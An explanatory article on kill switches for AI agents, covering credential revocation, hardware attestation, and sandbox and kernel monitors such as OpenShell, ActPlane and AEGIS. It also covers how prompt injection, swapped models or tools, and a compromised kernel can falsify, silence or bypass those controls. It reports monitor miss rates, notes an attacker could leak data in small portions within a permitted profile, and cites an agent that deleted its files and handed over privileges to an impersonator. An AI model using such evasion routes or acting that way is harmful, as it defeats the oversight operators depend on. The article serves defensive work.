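# Runtime kill switches for AI agents: ending a session when integrity checks fail, and why a compromised operating system can defeat software policies

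## Agent sessions, kill switches and integrity failures

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions and carries them out through tools. It can edit files, run commands, query databases and call other services. An agent session is one continuous run of an agent. It includes the agent's processes, credentials, connections to tools and any sub-agents, which are other agents it starts to do part of the work. A kill switch is a mechanism that ends a session or takes away its ability to act. A person can trigger it, or it can fire automatically.

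One reason to trigger a kill switch automatically is an integrity failure, which is a finding that the hardware, firmware, operating system or software the agent depends on has left its approved state, or that the system can no longer show that it is in that state. The finding rests on measurements, usually cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of a file or piece of memory that change if the original changes. The operator records the hashes of approved components in advance as reference values, and a later mismatch counts as a failure. Tying the kill switch to the integrity of the host (the machine the agent runs on and its operating system) covers a case that watching the agent can miss, where the agent looks normal but somebody else may control the machine.

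### A coding agent on a company server

Suppose a company runs a coding agent on one of its own servers to fix bugs in an internal web application. The agent holds a repository token, which lets it read and push code, and a credential for a database. It has started two sub-agents, one to run the tests and one to update software libraries. The language model may run in an AI company's data centre and send back the agent's next action over the network.

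Ending this session looks like a matter of ending one process. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, show why it is more than that. An agent's authority can survive in what they call carriers: tasks, credentials, queued messages, timers and pending operations that can still have effects after the agent's own process has gone. In their worked case a controller receives a successful reply to its cancellation request, revokes the token that started the work and sees the local process exit. A queue at another provider has already accepted a message, though, and a remote worker goes on to act on it. For the coding agent to be finished, all of this has to stop:

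- the agent's main process, and any commands it left running in the background;
- both sub-agents, wherever they run;
- the repository token, and any narrower token that the agent derived from it for a sub-agent;
- the database credential, and the database connections already open, since a database may check the credential only at login;
- work already handed over, such as a build that starts after a push, a scheduled job or a retry waiting in a queue;
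- whatever would relaunch the agent after it exits.

*Law at the Speed of AI*, a 2026 proposal for putting agents under legal control, also notes that stopping an agent may require action on each of its sub-agents. But if a second team's session relies on the same test-running sub-agent, killing it halts legitimate work, so the protocol that Zhu and Wang propose lets a shared sub-agent continue when it has separate, current authority. In their tests on simulated services, an action that the agent had already scheduled still went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only withdrew authority centrally. In the runs that also placed a block at the receiving service, the service rejected the action. None of these measures reverses what the agent did before the stop, such as pushing code.

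### The layers under the agent

A server is a stack of layers with hardware at the bottom. The next layer is firmware, software stored in the hardware's own chips that starts the machine. Many servers then have a hypervisor, which divides one physical machine into several virtual ones and keeps them apart. Each virtual machine has its own operating system, whose kernel, or core, controls memory, files, processes and network access for everything above it. Applications, including the agent, are the top layer.

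Each layer of a computer system depends on those below it. A program that reads a file gets the contents from the kernel and ordinarily has no independent way to verify them. In its 2022 report IR 8320, NIST, the US standards agency, describes the physical platform as the first layer of any layered defence and says its protections help ensure that higher-layer controls can be trusted.

### A misled agent, altered software and a captured operating system

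Someone can turn the coding agent against its owner without tampering with the server. A hostile instruction hidden in a bug report may be enough if the agent reads and obeys it, an attack usually called prompt injection. Impersonation also works. *The Law of Stop* (2026) recounts a documented case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. After an attack of this kind, the model and the kernel can still be the approved ones and every file on the server can still match its reference value, so an integrity check would correctly find no fault.

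An attacker who alters the agent's own software, by swapping the model, replacing a tool or editing the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), changes something that can be measured. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) simulated organisations whose agents send one another requests. Before each agent's model ran, they compared the model, one of the agent's tools and a hash of its system prompt with approved versions. Without any defences, none of the model swaps, 81% of the tool replacements and 27% of the prompt edits were stopped. With the checks on, all three kinds of attack were stopped every time. The 27% came from models that happened to refuse the altered instructions, which an operator can't rely on.

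Those results support a narrow conclusion. The tool check compared module and function names, which is a weaker test than hashing the code. The checks ran once, when a request first arrived, and in the same process as the rest of the simulation. Nguyen and Husain did not measure the host, and they treat instructions hidden in data as a separate problem that their checks do not address.

The remaining case is a compromised operating system. An attacker who controls the kernel can normally read the repository token from the agent's memory, run commands in the agent's name and feed false answers to any program running on top of the kernel that inspects the machine. An integrity check can detect the compromise only if its evidence comes from somewhere the kernel cannot rewrite and the attacker changed something the check measures. Signing the agent's activity log does not meet the first condition.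 *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out that a signature shows only that the record came from a key the agent's software holds, not what that software was.

One compromise can lead to another. A misled agent with permission to edit its own configuration can alter its own software, and one with administrator rights might damage the operating system. An integrity check may detect the resulting damage, but it cannot detect the instruction that led to it.

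### Attestation and the hardware behind it

In attestation, a system produces signed evidence about its state for another party to check. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes standards for attestation hardware, describes the process in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026). A device signs claims about itself using a key pair that its manufacturer has certified, then sends them to a verifier, which compares them with a policy. The group adds that access must depend on the result. The verdict has no effect on security if it only goes into a log that nobody reads.

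A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip that accumulates measurements and signs them with a key it does not release. As the machine starts, each stage hashes the next and records the hash in the chip before handing over control. Software that loads later can add to the record but cannot erase earlier entries.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of memory and computation that the processor protects from other software, including the host's kernel. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards for agents, gives Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP as examples. The Trusted Computing Group warns that a malicious host can still infer or influence what happens inside a TEE through side channels, which are indirect traces such as timing.

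A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processors, memory and operating system. If a host server's traffic passes through it, the card can inspect or block that traffic without relying on the host's kernel. NVIDIA's Sentry, a hardware design for monitoring agents, is also based on observing them from outside the host.

All of this hardware helps to establish that a system is the approved one, but not that the approved system is any good. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that attestation can show that the approved model scored a funding application, but a badly trained model passes as easily as a good one. A coding agent with a careless system prompt would also pass if its owner had approved it.

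### What sets off a kill switch

A kill switch has a sensor that observes, a decider that judges and an actuator that carries out the stop. Many products sold as kill switches are mainly actuators, with a person as the decider. CrowdStrike, a US security company, announced its AI Kill Switch on November 3, 2026. When an authorised administrator triggers it, the product stops the agent at a gateway, blocks it from launching again on the chosen machines and cuts off its access to the company network. CrowdStrike said that stopping the agent on the machine itself would come "soon". MuleSoft, a subsidiary of Salesforce, has an Agent Kill Switch that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

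Ariel Parnes, co-founder of the security company Mitiga, objected in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents* that "a brake doesn't tell you when to press it". CrowdStrike's wider product does monitor agents and detect attacks on them, which gives the administrator information to act on. But the administrator must still notice the problem, understand it and act before the agent is stopped.

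The main legislative proposal in the United States also relies on human orders. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop inference (the running of a trained model), end or suspend users' access, and shut a system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The definition covers sabotage of a shutdown instruction, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, concealment from a monitoring mechanism, and loss of control. It does not list a failed integrity check on a host as a covered incident by itself. Defying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

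The bill also works at a larger scale than an agent session. It covers systems whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing, and companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. If such a company stopped inference for the model behind the coding agent, the agent would receive no new actions, but the repository token would stay valid and the queued build would still run.

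The bill is not law. It was in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26, and Lieu was pressing for passage before this Congress ends in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A separate Senate proposal, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, would let the companies control the switch. Kennedy tried to fast-track it on September 16, but Rand Paul objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

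Other switches respond to the agent's behaviour. Axios reports that OpenAI uses an AI monitor to read other models' written reasoning and alert staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, and the company says it is working towards fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* mentions a kill switch from Trust3 AI that can already trigger automatically when an agent's security score drops below a set threshold.

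A behavioural trigger suits a misled agent, because the agent's behaviour may be the only thing that has changed. But the trigger works only if a person or a model recognises the bad behaviour. Axios reports a test from Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 in which monitors had ten chances to catch each of 40 simulated attacks. They missed 20 of the attacks on all ten tries and caught only eight on all ten.

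An integrity trigger does not depend on judging what the agent is trying to do, and it can work alongside other triggers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists abnormal call patterns, detected injections and a change of model or prompt as grounds for withdrawing an agent's credentials. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a design that revokes an agent's credential when an administrator orders it, the agent's mandate expires or a repeat attestation fails.

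A failed integrity check could stop the coding agent if an attacker installs an altered kernel on its server and the server restarts. The TPM, which is the sensor, would then hold a hash of the altered kernel. A verifier on another machine, the decider, would compare the TPM's signed measurements with the reference values and find a mismatch. The repository server and the database, the actuators, would then stop accepting the agent's credentials. The altered kernel could withhold the measurements, but this would also end the agent's access, because services that fail closed deny access when a check returns no result.

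The altered kernel controls no part of that arrangement. CrowdStrike's switch, by contrast, builds on a sensor that runs as software on the agent's machine, and the company plans to stop agents on that machine too.

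## Software that stops an agent from the same machine

As long as the kernel is intact, software on the agent's own machine can observe the agent closely and stop it quickly. How much this software can check depends on whether it runs inside the agent program, in a separate supervising process, or in the kernel.

Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) compared these positions in *guardscope*. They listed 15 routes by which an agent's decision can turn into an action and worked out which routes a control in each position would check. They then ran 15 test actions, covering four of the routes, and compared each control's log with a separate kernel-level recording. Their conclusions about the other 11 routes rest on analysis alone.

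### Checks inside the agent program

The program around a language model, or harness, carries out the tool calls that the model requests. A check in the harness runs just before each call and can use the tool's name, its arguments and the session's history to apply a rule such as "the coding agent may read the customer table but not change it".

As well as checking models, tools and prompts, Agent Trust Infrastructure checks every database read and write. Nguyen and Husain found that with a rule against changing another organisation's records, the system stopped 71% of such attempts, up from 16%. With a rule against processing the same transaction twice, it stopped 75% of those attempts, up from 15%. The second rule relies on a transaction number in the request, which some models left out. With all its checks on, the system stopped 80% of attacks across the 11 attack types that were tested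 in every configuration, up from 40%. The checks took about 174 microseconds per request, and agents completed ordinary tasks about as often as before.

A harness can check a tool call when it starts, but little that happens afterward. It can refuse a coding agent's request to run a test script, but once the script is running, the script's requests go straight to the kernel. In the runs by Toyoda and colleagues, harness-level controls checked all seven tool calls but none of the eight other actions, which included writing files, launching programs, reading credentials and connecting directly to the network. Adding a gateway, a checkpoint on the network route to the agent's tools, left the same eight actions unchecked.

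A harness check also shares a process with the agent, so code that takes over that process can change the check.

### A supervisor in another process

OpenShell, NVIDIA's runtime for AI agents, runs the agent in a sandbox that restricts its access to files and the network. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, the agent has no direct route out of the sandbox. Each connection request goes to a separate supervisor, which checks the destination and the requesting program against the operator's policy and refuses anything the policy does not list. For some kinds of traffic, the supervisor can also allow reads but block writes through the same service, according to NVIDIA's product overview.

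The supervisor also keeps the real credentials away from the agent. The coding agent would have only a placeholder for its repository token, and the supervisor would substitute the real token after approving a request, so code that took over the agent would have no token to copy. The supervisor is also a useful actuator because an operator can detach a credential or tighten the network rules while the agent is running. But changing the file or process restrictions requires destroying the sandbox and creating a new one.

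OpenShell has a small integrity check for programs that are permitted to use the network. It records a hash of each program when the program first connects. If the hash later changes, or the evidence is missing or contradictory, OpenShell blocks the connection but does not end the session. Because the reference hash is taken at the first connection, a program that an attacker altered before then would pass the check.

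The Linux kernel enforces the remaining restrictions. Its Landlock feature limits which files a process can reach, and its seccomp feature limits which system calls (requests to the kernel) the process can make. Both limits also apply to any program the agent launches. If the kernel can't apply a minimum set of file restrictions, the sandbox doesn't start.

Some of OpenShell's defaults are looser than this. When an operator writes rules about individual web requests, the supervisor logs violations but still forwards the traffic until the operator switches it to blocking. NVIDIA recommends starting this way to avoid breaking legitimate work, but if the operator never makes the switch, the supervisor never enforces those rules. Data could also leak through any permitted destination. For example, a misled coding agent could push stolen files to the repository it is supposed to use.

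NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes a supervisor that keeps its last good configuration when it cannot fetch a new one from the central control service. The existing restrictions stay in force during an outage, but an order to tighten them would not arrive until the connection returned.

Red Hat (2026) tested OpenShell by running a command that tried to send secrets to an outside server. The testers ran it directly inside the sandbox, so the model had no chance to refuse it. OpenShell blocked the transfer, but a comparison system that ran the agent in a virtual machine without OpenShell did not. The tests also showed that an attack on the kernel defeated OpenShell when it ran without a virtual machine. Anthropic likewise warns that processes in its agent sandbox, which combines file limits with a network proxy, share the host's kernel. NVIDIA (2026) pairs OpenShell with Sentry, an independent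 safeguard on separate hardware.

### Monitors in the kernel

Programs normally need the kernel to open a file, launch another program or connect to a network. A monitor in the kernel can catch actions that never appeared as tool calls, such as a code commit made by a script the agent wrote earlier. Many of these monitors use eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs at chosen points (hooks) in the kernel.

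Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) built ActPlane, a monitor that can block an operation or kill the process attempting it. Its rules cover the agent and every process it starts, and they can depend on earlier events. One example rule kills a process that tries to commit code unless the tests have run and passed. On 361 personal-assistant tasks, ActPlane prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without it. It slowed agent workloads by 1.9%.

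*ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes another kernel monitor, which works from a list of files that a person has marked in advance. Depending on the mark, the agent may use a file freely, may not touch it, or may read it but then loses network access. If the agent copies data from a file of the third kind into a second file, a process that reads the copy loses network access too. The monitor checks each attempt to send data as well as each new connection, to stop an agent from sending protected data over a connection it opened before reading the file.

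ContractWarden denies a forbidden action before it takes effect. It also delays the agent's program until the rules are in place, so the program doesn't start unprotected. All 570 runs across 19 security tests gave the intended result, but its developers chose the tests and limited their claims to listed files and supported operations.

This protection can slow programs considerably. On benchmarks that did little except open and read files, Cui and colleagues measured a slowdown of about 12% to 13% in a virtual machine and 36% to 62% on a physical one. ActPlane's slowdown on the same physical machine was 137% to 179%. The 1.9% slowdown for agent workloads is probably so much smaller because agents spend much of their time waiting for their models.

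A kernel monitor also has less context than a harness. It can record that a process opened a file, but not which tool call led to it or what the agent was trying to do. According to Toyoda and colleagues, a monitor in this position could check 13 of the 15 routes, and a fourteenth in some deployments. Five routes bypass every control above the kernel, including background processes that keep running after the tool call that started them has finished. A kill switch for the coding agent has to stop those processes too.

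Measured coverage was much lower when Toyoda and colleagues tested ActPlane. It checked seven of the 15 actions and killed one of those seven. The eight it missed were all seven tool calls and one network message for which it had no hook. ActPlane also failed to load on two other kernel versions they tried. They recommend combining a kernel monitor with checks in the harness, because the harness controls covered the tool calls ActPlane missed.

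### AEGIS

AEGIS combines a kernel-level sensor with an automatic decider and actuator. In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) designed it for supercomputing clusters, where many users' agents share machines and storage. They were concerned with agents that hold valid credentials but follow an attacker's instructions. Ordinary access controls allow anything such an agent does within its user's permissions.

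AEGIS gives each agent a profile of what its task requires. The profile specifies which files, network addresses and tools the agent may use, how much data it may move, how long it may run and whether it may share data with other agents. A user can write the profile, start from a template or have a language model draft one from the task description. AEGIS ties the profile to the job's number in Slurm, the software that schedules work on the cluster, so that an attacker cannot substitute a more permissive profile.

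An eBPF program on each machine records six system calls: those that open, read and write files, connect to the network, send data over it, and launch programs. By default, a collector on the same machine bundles the agent's file accesses, its data totals and a hash of its process state every second, then signs the bundle and sends it to a central verifier. The verifier issues random challenges, which are meant to prevent delayed reports. It also compares agents with one another, because if one agent writes a file and another reads it soon afterwards, the two may be using the file to pass data covertly.

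The verifier rates each bundle as compliant or as a minor, moderate, severe or critical violation. The four kinds of violation lead to different responses:

- for a minor violation, AEGIS throttles the agent's processor and memory use;
- for a moderate one, it withdraws the agent's permissions on shared storage;
- for a severe one, it suspends the job;
- for a critical one, it terminates the job and revokes its credentials.

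Only the last response, suspension, comes close to ending an agent session. It stops the agent's processes, but the design does not revoke credentials at that level, so an attacker who had already copied them could still use them.

Li and colleagues tested the complete sensing and judging path on one 256-core server. They ran each of four attacks three times, and AEGIS detected every attack in the first bundle after it began.

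| Attack | What AEGIS detected | Median delay | Data sent before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile instructions in a shared data file | A forbidden file and an unapproved network address | 500.27 ms | 68 bytes |
| Hostile instructions left in temporary storage by another user's job | A breach of the network rules | 500.13 ms | 50 bytes |
| A compromised tool that returns hidden instructions | Access to a sensitive file and a breach of the rules on sending data | 500.19 ms | 519 bytes |
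| Several agents moving data together | A forbidden file and a covert exchange between agents | 500.19 ms | 503 bytes |

The delays are almost identical because the team launched each attack halfway through a one-second reporting interval. An attack just after a report would have gone undetected for nearly a full second. When the team varied the interval, the delay changed with it, from 50 milliseconds with a report every 100 milliseconds to five seconds with a report every ten seconds. Shorter intervals required only slightly more processing. The verifier used 0.44% of processor time at 100 milliseconds, 0.04% at one second and 0.004% at ten seconds.

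Recording the system calls added more overhead than evaluating them. Opening files took 24% longer, reading them 28% longer and making network connections 4% longer. These are worst cases, since each test repeated a single kind of call without pause. In simulations of a mixed workload, the total overhead rose from 1.1% with ten agents to 4.0% with 500.

The team also replayed the attacks in a controlled test and switched off parts of AEGIS to see which mattered. Removing any one of the data limits, the check for sensitive files, the comparison between agents or the search for known attack phrases let exactly one of the four attacks through. Rules about file paths caught none on their own. The search for attack phrases is off by default, so the default setup would have caught three of the four attacks in this test. Conventional data-loss prevention, file auditing and a strict sandbox each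 caught two of the same attacks, and a tool that analysed each agent separately caught none.

### How far the AEGIS results go

AEGIS detected the attack in all 12 live trials, but the trials repeated only four attacks, which Li and colleagues designed along with AEGIS itself. The repetitions show that AEGIS responds consistently, but they give little indication of how it would handle an attacker who knew the profile and stayed within it. For instance, if the profile allows the agent to send a certain amount of data to its model provider, an attacker could send secrets in small portions without breaking any rule. Li and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS cannot treat an action as a violation if the profile permits it.

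There is also little evidence on false alarms. AEGIS raised no alerts on six legitimate workflows containing 42 actions, some deliberately close to the limits. Even if those actions were a random sample of normal work, zero alerts in 42 would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 7%. An agent that takes thousands of actions a day could not work under a kill switch with that rate.

In the live trials, AEGIS probably detected the first three attacks in the table only after the theft was complete. They had sent 68, 50 and 519 bytes by then, the same totals as in the controlled test, where every attack succeeded in sending its data out. Any of these messages could hold an access token, which is often only a few dozen characters long. AEGIS could still have prevented a larger theft afterwards. To stop the first message, it would need to deny the action in advance, as ContractWarden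 does, and that requires somebody to have marked the right file.

The reported delays also end at detection, so the half second covers the sensor and the decider but not the actuator. Li and colleagues did not measure how long Slurm then takes to suspend or terminate a job, or how long a revoked credential continues to work.

### What AEGIS and Agent Trust Infrastructure take on trust

Li and colleagues call their method "behavioral attestation". Software on the monitored machine, rather than a TPM, collects and signs the evidence. They assume that the attacker starts without root access (full administrative control of the machine) and that the kernel, collector and scheduler are trustworthy. An attacker who gained root access during a session could break those assumptions and sign false reports.

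Agent Trust Infrastructure checks the agent's configuration just before a run, while AEGIS monitors what the agent does during the run. AEGIS can catch a misled agent that passes the configuration check, if the agent breaks its AEGIS profile. But it might miss a swapped model that the configuration check would catch, because such a model may never break the profile. The substitute that Nguyen and Husain used, for example, did the job it was given.

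Running both would cover more attacks, but neither measures the host. Nguyen and Husain also released their checks as a software package, separate from the simulation. With it, an organisation can require a signed report on the model, tools and prompt with each request from another organisation's agent. The machine running the agent produces the report, and Nguyen and Husain state that the package cannot detect a false report from a compromised host. A compromised kernel could likewise give the AEGIS collector false data.

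## How a compromised operating system defeats software checks

A program gets nearly all its information about the computer from the kernel, including the contents of files, the list of running processes, the time and the state of its network connections. It also relies on the kernel to stop another process or send a message. A kill switch that runs as a program on the host therefore depends on the kernel both for the information it checks and for carrying out its commands.

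AEGIS moves the sensor into the kernel, but this dependence remains because an attacker who controls the kernel can alter anything inside it.

### Five ways a kill switch on the host can fail

Suppose an attacker gains control of the kernel on the coding agent's server, where the company has installed a complete kill switch. A monitor hashes the agent's files every few seconds and records its network connections. A policy program compares the results with approved values. If a hash doesn't match, the policy program kills the agent and its sub-agents and deletes the repository token and the database credential from the server. If something is merely unusual, it alerts the security team, who can order the stop.

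An attacker who controls the kernel can give the monitor false inputs. Suppose the attacker has altered the program that runs the agent's tests. When the monitor reads the file to hash it, the kernel can return the approved contents, so the hash matches even though the server is running the altered version. The kernel can also leave a process or a connection out of the lists it gives the monitor. The kill switch then works as designed but doesn't end the session, because no check has failed.

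The policy program and its rules are in memory that the kernel manages, so an attacker who controls the kernel can add an altered program's hash to the approved list or make the policy program accept everything. Signing the rules does not prevent this, because the code that verifies the signature is in the same memory.

An attacker who controls the kernel can suppress the alerts that would prompt a person to end the session. The monitor may detect an unfamiliar connection and the policy program may send an alert, but the alert leaves the server through the kernel's network software. The attacker can discard it there and still let through the routine messages that show the monitor is running. Because those messages keep arriving, a rule that fails closed when they stop would not help.

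An attacker who controls the kernel can also read the agent's repository token and database credential from its memory, or from the memory of a supervisor that holds them on the same machine. OpenShell's placeholder tokens protect the real ones from a misled agent but not from the host's kernel. Once the attacker has copied the repository token to another computer, the copy works until the repository server refuses it, even if the original is deleted or the agent's server is switched off.

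Finally, a compromised kernel can ignore a request to kill the agent's process. It can report success, leave the agent running and hide it from the process list that the policy program checks afterwards. In Zhu and Wang's example of a failed cancellation, the local process did exit and the leftover work was elsewhere, but here the process may not have exited at all. A time limit that relies on the server's clock has the same weakness. A rule that ends every session after eight hours will not fire on time if the kernel reports that only three have passed.

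Software checks on a compromised host can still detect an attack. It is hard to keep false answers consistent, and an attacker who hides a process may forget to hide its network connection. The repository server's records may show a push that is missing from the agent's log. The monitor may also catch the attacker before they reach the kernel, and they cannot recall a report that has already left the host. A report of a problem is therefore worth acting on, but a clean report is much weaker evidence because a healthy host and one with a well-hidden compromise can produce the same report.

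### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described the underlying requirements. It reported the conclusions of an expert panel for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. The panel was most concerned about what it called a malicious user, who has legitimate access to the computer and writes programs to get around its controls. A coding agent that has obeyed a hidden instruction fits this description well, because it has a valid account and its job is to write and run programs.

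The panel proposed basing such systems on a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of permitted uses. The list can be a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the permitted operations in the cells.

Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

- The system must always invoke it. If some programs can skip the check, they become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
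- It must be tamper-proof, since an attacker who can change the mechanism can make it approve anything.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know whether it works correctly in every case.

Anderson then applied the requirements to a Honeywell computer of the period and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a reference monitor of a kind. But programs relied on the operating system for essential work such as reading and writing data, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so the system did not always invoke the check. The whole operating system could not serve as the reference monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to verify and several test teams had shown it was not tamper-proof by breaking into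 it. Anderson thought a similar criticism applied to every other commercial system.

Today's checks on agents do not meet the same requirements. Harness checks and ActPlane both miss some actions even on a healthy host, so the system does not always invoke them. No check on the host is tamper-proof against an attacker who controls the kernel, because that attacker can bypass or rewrite it.

The size requirement is easier to overlook. Li and colleagues built AEGIS from about 4,300 lines of code, which a careful team could review. But AEGIS does not check what the kernel does, so by Anderson's rule the kernel is part of the security mechanism. The team would have to verify AEGIS together with the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines of source code. Any one machine uses only part of that code, but that part is still far larger than GCOS III.

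Anderson did see one way to get useful security from an imperfect operating system, by preventing users from writing programs. A system that offered only database queries could be secure enough if it checked every query and users had no other way in. The remaining risk was that somebody had hidden a weakness in the software while building or maintaining it. An agent that answers customers' questions through a few fixed queries is similar, since it has far fewer ways to attack the kernel than an agent that can run any command. The coding agent could not test its own code under that restriction.

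For general use, the panel recommended putting the security functions in a small "security kernel". This could be the core of a new operating system or run underneath several complete ones, much as a hypervisor does.

### Moving parts of the kill switch off the host

A company can also put parts of the kill switch where the host's kernel cannot alter them. The table below assumes that the attacker fully controls the kernel on the coding agent's server but has not compromised anything else. "Separate hardware" means a component such as a DPU.

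| Part | On the host | On a remote server | In separate hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Nothing reliable survives. The attacker can falsify or silence it. | It still observes the requests it receives, such as pushes and database queries. It cannot observe activity that stays on the host. | It still observes what reaches it directly, such as network traffic passing through a DPU. |
| Decider | The attacker can change its rules or its verdict. | Its rules survive, but it may be judging false evidence. | Its rules survive, but it may be judging false evidence. |
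| Actuator | The attacker can ignore or reverse the stop. | It can still refuse the agent's credentials. It cannot end processes on the host. | It can still block the host's traffic if that traffic passes through it. It cannot cancel credentials copied to another machine. |

Moving only the decision to a remote verifier protects the comparison of hashes, but a compromised server can still falsify the hashes it sends. If the monitor on the coding agent's server sends the approved hashes instead of the actual ones, the verifier will find a match and approve the machine. Anderson described a version of this problem in early computer networks, where each computer accepted messages from the others on the "questionable basis" that the sender was secure, so one captured machine could endanger the whole network.

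*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* compares an agent's signed record of its actions to a logbook kept by an aircraft's crew. A flight recorder is more trustworthy because its manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it. Sending the logbook to a better investigator would not make it as trustworthy as a flight recorder, because the crew still writes it.

The paper also separates the verifier from the relying party, the service that acts on the verdict. For the coding agent, the repository server could be a relying party, and it would not need to interpret kernel measurements. But if the verifier ran on the agent's own server, the attacker could forge the verdict too.

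Even sound evidence usually has to pass through the compromised host to reach the verifier. In *PDRIMA*, a design for checking protected software on small devices, Mao and Chang (2025) assume an attacker who controls the device's main operating system and its network connection. This attacker can change, replay or discard messages to the verifier. The verifier can detect changes by checking signatures, and replays by sending a fresh random challenge. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* describes a small experiment on an emulated TPM in which a simple verifier rejected an old report sent in answer to a new challenge. It also rejected a genuine report paired with a false record of the agent's actions.

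However, signing a report doesn't guarantee that it arrives. Mao and Chang exclude denial-of-service attacks, including blocked messages, from their analysis. The remote service therefore has to fail closed, so that an attacker who blocks the reports also loses the agent's access.

Remote actuators are useful because the kernel on the agent's server does not control them. When the repository server refuses a token, it blocks any request that uses it, whether the request comes from the agent, an attacker on the same machine or someone with a copy of the token in another country. The database can also refuse requests, as can an AI company that runs the agent's model.

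But refusing credentials does not remove the attacker from the server. Even without the model, they can still read the code and data stored there, destroy files or try to reach other machines. Ending that access takes separate hardware that can isolate the server, or a person who disconnects it. A remote actuator also has to receive the order to refuse credentials, so it will not act if it depends entirely on a monitor that the attacker has deceived.

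The remaining step is to run the check outside the operating system it inspects. Mao and Chang list several systems that do this from inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), including one from Samsung that periodically inspects a device's main kernel. They also cite attacks on TEEs, which is why their own design checks the software inside one. The same reasoning applies to hypervisors, the layer beneath virtual machines. Google Cloud's *Announcing M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that attackers use control of hypervisors to bypass defences inside the virtual machines they run.

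### How often intruders disable security software

Antivirus programs and other endpoint security software run on the host, as a host-based kill switch would, so their record gives a rough idea of how such a switch would fare. The figures below come from companies that investigate break-ins for clients, and they cover ordinary computers rather than machines running AI agents.

Cisco Talos (2025), Cisco's threat-research arm, found that ransomware attackers tried to disable poorly configured security products in most of the incidents it handled in 2024 and succeeded nearly half the time. In a separate summary on ransomware, Cisco Talos (2025) wrote that attackers tried in most cases, "almost always succeeding". These statements seem to conflict, but both may be true if "nearly half the time" refers to all attacks and not just to attempts. The Cisco Talos blog reported that ransomware attackers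 successfully disabled security software in 48% of their attacks, which would fit if they tried in slightly more than half of all attacks and nearly always succeeded.

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found lower rates across a broader set of cases. In its *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which covers investigations from 2025, intruders interfered with defences in 16.5% of cases. They disabled or modified security tools in 10.2%, changed a firewall in 9.0% and turned off Windows event logging in 4.4%. A single case can count towards several of these figures.

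The difference is probably largely due to the kinds of attack in each sample. Ransomware is easy to notice, and its operators have a strong reason to disable security software before they encrypt anything. Mandiant's cases also include spies, people who steal data from cloud services, and fraudulent employees, who may all do better by leaving the security software alone. Some spies avoided it altogether by working from network equipment that could not run it.

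Neither company's figures measure how likely a given attack is to succeed. Firms call in investigators after something has gone wrong, so the samples largely leave out attacks that security software stopped. They also leave out interference that nobody noticed. The figures do establish that attackers routinely disable protection on the host during real intrusions.

This evidence does not establish that attackers usually control the kernel when they disable security products. Cisco Talos attributes many of the successful attacks to organisations leaving their security products on default settings. A kill switch on the coding agent's server could fail for the same reason if its settings let an ordinary administrator turn it off, because an attacker with an administrator's password could then do the same.

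### Signed drivers, kernel lockdown and patching

Modern operating systems defend their kernels, so one could argue that the five failures are too rare to design around. Much of the concern is about drivers, which operate hardware and often run inside the kernel. According to *Unveiling BYOVD threats* (2025), an article from the French research institute EURECOM, Windows loads only digitally signed kernel drivers. It also prevents even administrators from modifying antivirus services or the kernel's memory. Linux has a lockdown mode that stops administrators from loading unsigned kernel code or directly changing the running kernel. Patching removes flaws that attackers could use to get around these defences.

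Mandiant's data give this reply some support. Investigators found intruders exploiting a software flaw to gain higher privileges in only 1.0% of cases. The spacing of the published percentages implies a total of about 410 cases, so 1.0% is roughly four, and some of those may not have involved the kernel. Mandiant's list of techniques does not include rootkits, which alter an operating system to hide an intruder. Successful rootkits are hard to find, so the true number may be higher, but these figures give no evidence that kernel compromise is common.

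These defences also make software kill switches more useful. An attacker who becomes an administrator can usually take over the kernel as well, but with these defences in place the attacker must exploit another flaw to do so. If the operating system also protects the monitor from administrators, the monitor can keep working after an administrator's account is compromised. This is a substantial gain because intruders often disable ordinary security software, and a company should want it whatever else it installs.

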